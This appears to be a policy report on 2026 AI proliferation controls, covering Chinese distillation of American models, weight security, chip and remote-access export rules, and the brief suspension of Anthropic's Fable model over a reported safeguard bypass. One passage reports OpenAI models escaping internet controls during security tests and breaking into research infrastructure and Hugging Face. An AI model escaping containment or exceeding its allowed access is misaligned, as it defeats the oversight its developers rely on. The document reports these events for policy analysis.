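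A larger campaign followed between 22 April and 5 June, when people affiliated with Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a letter from Anthropic to two senators reported by Reuters (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many paying customers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press (2026) that separating distillation from legitimate requests was like looking for "needles in an enormous haystack".

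Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it competes with the companies it names and supports export controls on chips, which it says distillation makes more necessary. That argument is only partly convincing, because a distiller needs advanced chips to train on the answers but not to collect them. Reports from other companies give the accusations some corroboration. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that OpenAI told a House committee in the same month that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and that Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

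### The September advisory

The US government made the accusation itself on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA is the main American agency for electronic intelligence, and CISA is the civilian agency for cyber defence. The three agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

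The companies allegedly access the models directly, through cloud companies that resell them, and through services that combine many models and hide who is asking. They also allegedly use a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another.

The agencies judge that the companies did all this "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered or paid for it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged by Chinese leaders but not directed by them. The difference matters for the response, because a government that only knew what its companies were doing can stop them without admitting responsibility.

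The agencies recommend three main defences. AI companies should watch for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They should share what they find with competitors, cloud companies and resellers, since a distiller who spreads requests across several providers may look ordinary to each one. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This third defence is the hardest to use well, because an innocent customer whom the provider wrongly suspects gets worse answers without being told, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of what they receive.

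### Testing the "critical core" claim

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which used software to switch routes when one was blocked. This evidence shows that the companies value distillation, but not how much of a model's ability comes from it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers and comparing the results.

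Some details in the agencies' account conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, so DeepSeek can't have trained the original V3 or R1 on them. These include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). The last three also came out after the period the agencies give for the distillation, late 2024 to mid-2025.

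The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" loosely for the whole series, since DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025. MiniMax's entry has the same problem, possibly for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the alleged sources for its M2 model, came out in November 2025, a few weeks after M2. Read literally, though, the list implies that DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025 came from American models that did not yet exist.

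Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which is hard to describe as a restricted capability. The more serious accusation is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had said much the same in July, but *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) pointed out that he didn't explain how the government knew. The dates make this possible but leave little time. Fable was still a recent release when Anthropic switched it off on 12 June because of a licence order, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. The first stage of training a model that size takes weeks or months, so Moonshot probably added Fable's answers in the second stage, when the model was already largely built.

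Developers use trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, far more than the billions of distilled tokens the agencies describe. Those billions could still make up much of the second stage, where a few thousand good examples can change what a model does. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) judged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company, and the advisory hasn't settled the question. Distillation probably saved the six companies a good deal of time and money in the second stage, but the case that it is the core of their work as a whole is much weaker, especially for DeepSeek.

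The agencies have a stronger case on cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The fees for that data were probably small. If an answer runs to 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek would have cost about $4,500, and all 16 million about $480,000. The main omission from the $5.6 million is the earlier research, both DeepSeek's own and the far more expensive work that produced the teacher models. A company that can buy the results of such research for half a million dollars has an obvious reason to do so.

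### Denials and a concession

The Chinese embassy called the American accusations "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer. A more detailed reply from Fudan University, in Shanghai, presents distillation as standard practice and cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on data from OpenAI's models. It also credits Chinese companies with inventions that can't have come from Claude's answers, such as DeepSeek's more efficient methods of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others.

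Fudan's charge of double standards is partly fair. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fudan also says that American companies distil Chinese models, citing the coding company Cursor, which built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example doesn't support the charge, because Cursor used weights that Moonshot had published and didn't need false accounts. The charge is also more relevant to who deserves sympathy than to security, because a Chinese intelligence service gains the same capability however the American developer got its training data.

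In April 2026 Kratsios's office at the White House sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. As quoted in Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026), the memorandum concedes that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is compatible with the advisory, since a company could depend on distillation and still fall short of the models it copies. It also suggests that benchmarks may understate how far distilled models lag, because such a model can do well on problems that resemble its training set and badly on unfamiliar ones.

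### The American response

So far the government has mostly offered information. In NSTM-4, it promised to tell AI companies who was distilling their models and how, and to develop best practices with them. In June, GovExec (2026) reported that a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on preventing the theft and copying of models. The September advisory included some of the information promised in NSTM-4. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to have NIST write guidance for companies.

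OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As of April they were sharing little, because their lawyers were unsure how much competition law allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission removed a similar doubt by announcing that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the writer of the two Just Security articles, has asked for an equivalent statement on distillation. Such a statement would take few resources, and it would address the lack of information-sharing that distillers exploit when they spread their requests across several providers.

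Congress has considered stronger measures. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was introduced on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, 2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models and the resellers that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names and update Congress annually for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add each of them to the Entity List, which would restrict their purchases of American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their property in the United States. Just Security defends this discretion as leverage, because the president can offer not to freeze a company's property if it stops extracting capabilities.

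According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics find the bill's definition of extraction too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite whenever they like. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence against each entity named. Both changes seem sensible. The advisory's mistakes over dates show what can go wrong when a government publishes accusations that outsiders can't check.

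The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it and calling for Entity List action against the companies involved. The Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek even though an interagency committee considered it a security risk. Freifeld attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, but Alibaba is contesting the decision.

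Just Security argues that sanctions are necessary because technical defences don't change the incentives for distillers, who gain a lot and lose, at worst, some accounts. The argument is persuasive, but the record of the Entity List is less encouraging. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By mid-2026, according to the advisory, Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in August it released the GLM-5.3 model that so worried American officials. Zhipu might have done better still without the listing, but its case shows that a listed company can keep distilling. This is unsurprising, since the distillers were already getting their answers through accounts they were not allowed to have.

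Criminal charges look even less promising. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets when the developer sells them to the public. A charge of unauthorised computer access might fit the fake accounts better, but American courts can rarely reach defendants who stay in China.

### Theft of weights and trade secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model at full quality and without the provider's filters. Theft also works on models that a company keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers, and whose answers a distiller may therefore never see. But the thief doesn't learn how to build the next model, and the stolen one may be out of date within a year. Trade secrets such as training methods, data recipes and chip designs are harder to use but can stay valuable for longer.

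In the best-known prosecution, the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A San Francisco jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026. The files he took described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres but did not include a model's weights.

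There is much less evidence of stolen weights. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) describes theft by DeepSeek as unlikely, because secondary signs were lacking, but says it could not be ruled out. Probably only the victim would notice such a theft. GLM-5's weights take up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and copying them out at a gigabit per second would take about an hour and 40 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take almost a week. Such a cap is practical because the text of a model's answers takes up very little space, but it doesn't stop an employee who can carry the weights out on a hard drive.

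*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
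| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last two levels are far apart. RAND pictured a routine state operation as about 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and a top-priority one as about 1,000 working for several years with up to $1 billion. It thought any company would need years of work and help from governments to reach level 5. RAND set these levels before AI agents could break into networks by themselves. Such agents probably let a smaller team do what RAND expected of a larger one, so a company that met level 3 in 2024 may not meet it now with the same defences.

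### How secure the laboratories are

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and concluded that the gap between the adoption of AI and its security is still widening. They write that AI laboratories face threats from states that no company can meet alone. Their participants ranked a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important measure, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents.

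Several other items on the list still need further development. "Confidential computing", ranked fourth, protects weights inside a sealed part of the chip while the model is running, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Some of the study's lead researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the study for this reason.

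Incidents in 2026 also suggest that the laboratories' defences have weaknesses. In April, according to Security Management, Anthropic investigated claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, although people can have access to a model without having its weights. In July, during security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. Hansen cites the episode as a reason to regulate AI. It also suggests a risk of theft, because a foreign intelligence service with a comparable model and a foothold inside the company might manage something similar.

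Nobody outside the AI laboratories can say with confidence which of RAND's security levels the laboratories have reached. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that the field still lacks an agreed way to check. A government deciding whether to rely on a company's promise to keep a dangerous model to itself therefore has to largely trust the company's account of its own security.

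## Controls on chips and rented computing

Someone who has stolen or downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and someone distilling a model needs chips to train on its answers. The United States has therefore built much of its policy against AI proliferation around chips. Until November 2026, this policy had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they were not allowed to buy.

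### Why governments control chips

Anyone can copy a file of weights, but a government that wants more computing power has to get more chips. AI chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The US government claims jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American technology.

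Training and running a model both require chips, so chip controls can limit even a government that already has the model's weights. But chips are harder to track once they leave the factory, because an eight-chip server fits on a pallet and nobody routinely checks where it is. One of several bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

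### From the first ban to licensed sales

The first controls, in October 2022, covered fast chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. The Commerce Department closed that loophole with new rules in October 2023, which Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) lists along with later corrections. In December 2024 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. A month later BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to check more carefully whom they were making chips for.

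The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious version of these controls. This "diffusion rule" would have required licences to export chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies, and it also covered the weights of some closed models. Most other countries would have received an allocation of computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 such chips per country. Allies and chip companies objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration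 said it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

Meanwhile it relaxed the controls on China itself. Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, does not. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and an American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen the chips' remote users. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.

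These terms apply only to chips that stay in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An internet company in Hangzhou may therefore get a licence for chips that its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would probably be refused, even though American officials can inspect data centres much more easily in Malaysia than in China.

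### The remote access rule

Renting computing capacity was legal because of an old interpretation of export law. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that interpretation to January 2009, when BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. By 2026 Chinese companies were reportedly leasing capacity in South-East Asia on chips they couldn't import (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

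The administration moved to stop this on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule controls the chips that rental services use and mostly leaves the services alone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s). The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for a Malaysian bank and then switch them to a Chinese company.

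A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Hong Kong or Macau, even if the customer is a subsidiary registered elsewhere. The same test applies to every country under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the rule, suppliers are also expected to look for indirect ownership and control, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

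A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies with American headquarters don't need the country licence if monthly reports are filed, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are also exempt. The first exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries.

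| Part of the rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chips, both for data centres above the threshold and for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | About 19 December 2026 |
| End of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold to get a licence | About 17 February 2027 |

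### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor and has been renting 1,000 H200s to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese internet company since the summer. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent. The chips add up to 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold, so the operator has until about 17 February to get a licence. If it keeps renting them out without a licence, it risks restrictions on future chip purchases. The exemption may apply if the subsidiary uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers.

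The operator could instead cut the rental to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, and continue without a licence. But if it then rents 100 chips to a second Chinese-owned company, the total rises to 12.6 million. The threshold appears to apply to all such customers together, since the rule refers to computing provided to "companies" in the plural. Moving some of the chips to a second building wouldn't lower the total if a network lets the two sites work as one. Even if the operator drops all its Chinese customers, it now needs a licence for every new shipment of advanced chips, because it is in Malaysia and its headquarters are not in the United States.

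The threshold still allows a good deal of computing. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. The H800 computes about as fast as the H200, so 760 H200s could repeat that run in about five months. If training has become more efficient at the estimated rate Kembery cites, they could now reach the same performance in about three weeks. A fixed threshold therefore allows more each year. About 760 chips could also run some 30 uncompressed copies of Kimi K3, at three servers each, which would be plenty for many intelligence operations. The rule does little to stop an Iranian or North Korean front company from renting three servers, although sanctions may help prevent this.

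It is better suited to its stated purpose of making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and the provision on linked sites prevents a company from assembling that many through small rentals. A large, visible customer like Alibaba also has more trouble hiding its ownership than a front company would.

### Megaspeed

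Renting differs from diversion, which was always illegal and in which a company imports chips into a permitted country and secretly sends them on to a forbidden one. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and American officials suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. That arrangement would not by itself show that any chips went to China. Its legality is less clear than it once seemed, because the November rule also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier rentals were legal.

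In a joint statement reported by ABC News, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran it. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said an earlier investigation of Huang had found no basis for further prosecution, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

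Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion buys 300,000 chips. If most of them stayed in South-East Asia, Chinese companies probably gained much more from legal rental than from smuggling.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The seven include Megaspeed's subsidiaries and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant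 risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denies diverting any restricted chips, according to Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026).

The US controls depend on cooperation from other countries. Malaysia is advising its data centres not to serve the seven companies, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that it may legislate to monitor how data centres use advanced chips. Malaysia also pointed out that one of the three companies the United States had listed under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, does not operate there. Tan identifies the company as Indonesian. Singapore is more guarded about cooperating. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) quotes Wong as saying, "We do not enforce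 America's export controls," though he added that Singapore doesn't want companies to use it to get around them.

### Listings held back

The delay in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed caused a dispute within the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to act. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

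Five months earlier, Reuters had reported a much larger delay for the same reason. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the administration had held back the listings of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. An interagency committee had approved all of these listings in 2025, a step that normally leads to a listing. CXMT's may matter more than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek can rent computing or use other companies' chips, but Chinese chipmakers need a domestic source of advanced memory, and CXMT is the leading candidate.

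The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-2026, the slowest pace since 2008, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that such a pause weakens the whole list because smugglers keep setting up new intermediaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) announced a broader rule that would have helped. It extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, so a listed company could no longer avoid them by founding a subsidiary. Six weeks later the bureau suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

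An administration can have good reasons to give up a listing in exchange for something else it wants from Beijing. But if listings come and go with trade talks, suppliers have less reason to turn down questionable customers, and those customers have more time to stock up.

### How many chips China gets

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough, mostly because people outside the trade can see so little of it. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the median would be enough for a very large training cluster if one company had all the chips.

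China's own production was also limited in 2025. That June, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Kessler had a reason to give a low figure because he was defending his department's policy, and output may have grown a lot since then. Even so, his estimate is awkward for the administration given its January 2026 terms. A licensed sale of 500,000 H200s would bring in two and a half times as many chips as his maximum for Huawei in 2025, and each H200 is faster than an Ascend chip of that time. Sales on that scale would matter more than smuggling.

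Chinese companies have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026 Alibaba said it expected growth in its AI revenue to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba was counting on its own chips to soften the long-term effect of the limits on remote access. Liang's remark is the better evidence, since his company was doing well and had no bad results to excuse. Alibaba was speaking to investors, and a slowdown can have other causes.

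Another sign is how much business the November rule disrupted. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never be built, because operators had reserved it for Chinese clients. He is one unnamed source, and some of those contracts were speculative bets on electricity prices. But if he is even roughly right, Chinese companies were planning to rent on a very large scale, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough chips at home.

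### Do the controls slow China down?

The case for controls is that a company with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within several months of the frontier in most tests. This is weak evidence for critics' claim that the controls failed, because for four years Chinese companies could rent restricted chips, buy weaker ones legally, and distil American models to get around some of the shortage. Their progress under such loose controls is not enough to determine what strict ones would do. It is also weak evidence that the controls worked, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them.

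Critics also argue that the controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Nvidia loses sales to the controls, so he isn't neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese cloud company that can't rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and its engineers will write software that makes Huawei's chips easier for other customers to use. By contrast, sales to China keep developers there dependent on Nvidia's software.

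Beijing would probably pursue substitutes anyway. It set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made specially for them. Offering more American chips doesn't remove the wish for independence if the government is telling companies to refuse them. The controls do guarantee Huawei customers, but Chinese factories also need advanced machines and memory to make the chips, and the United States and its allies restrict those too. The substitution argument is therefore stronger if Washington blocks only the chips than if it also blocks the machines. A Senate bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that the machines aren't fully blocked.

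A related argument is that scarcity makes engineers more efficient, and DeepSeek's work on V3 supports it. DeepSeek designed the training around the slow connections between its H800 chips, reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. But it published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on many more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect efficiency gains in general to widen access while also letting the developers with the most compute build more capable systems. Chip controls are thus more likely to preserve an American lead in the most demanding systems than to keep an adversary from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into a poorly defended network.

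## Restricting access to the models, and whom that delays

Chip controls don't stop an adversary from opening an account with an American AI company. In June 2026, the US government tried to prevent this for two of the most capable hosted models. The attempt lasted 18 days and cut off all users, including Americans.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the more capable Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within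 hours. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The government's reason was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to calls that Amazon and at least five other companies made to senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, which makes it less likely that a rival invented the problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. People close to the company deny this. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest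 AI models*, one of them says that officials gave no details in their first call and just asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic objected the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. It also said no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic argued that no provider can prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to all providers would stop new releases altogether. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process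 set out in law.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the company also promised its government partners access to new models before release.

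This outcome fits Anthropic's account of the bypass better than Sacks's. If Amazon had found a way to unlock everything, a filter aimed at one technique would probably not have satisfied the government. But officials did not publish their technical evidence at the time, so outsiders could not check either account. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that restrictions are hard to sustain when comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Such capabilities may well have been available, but the government lifted the order after getting a repair and several commitments, so it may simply have got what it wanted.

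### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, without public consultation, that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians in Canada.

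Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic "exports" when a foreigner uses Claude. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law most clearly, since it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic might need to repair the safeguards.

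A model's answers might count as exports if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, which supports this theory. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

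The Commerce Department's past statements weaken the case that existing export law covers remote access to models. The department said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and neither does potential access. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the opinions behind the department's old view of rented computing also covered software used over the cloud. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

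The government's best reply is probably the risk of distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover object code. The comparison isn't perfect, because a distiller can train a useful student model without recovering any of the teacher's design. Still, distillation is a better argument for changing the law than for reading "release" so broadly.

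Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the matter. The November rule on rented computing mostly avoided this difficulty by controlling the chips. The administration can also achieve a lot by asking companies to limit access voluntarily. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so without a licence order.

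### Why published weights mostly escape

US export regulations generally don't cover "published" technology, meaning technology its owner has made available to the public without limits on passing it on. The diffusion rule, which covered the weights of some closed models, kept this exemption. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that many open-weight models would fall outside it, depending on their licences.

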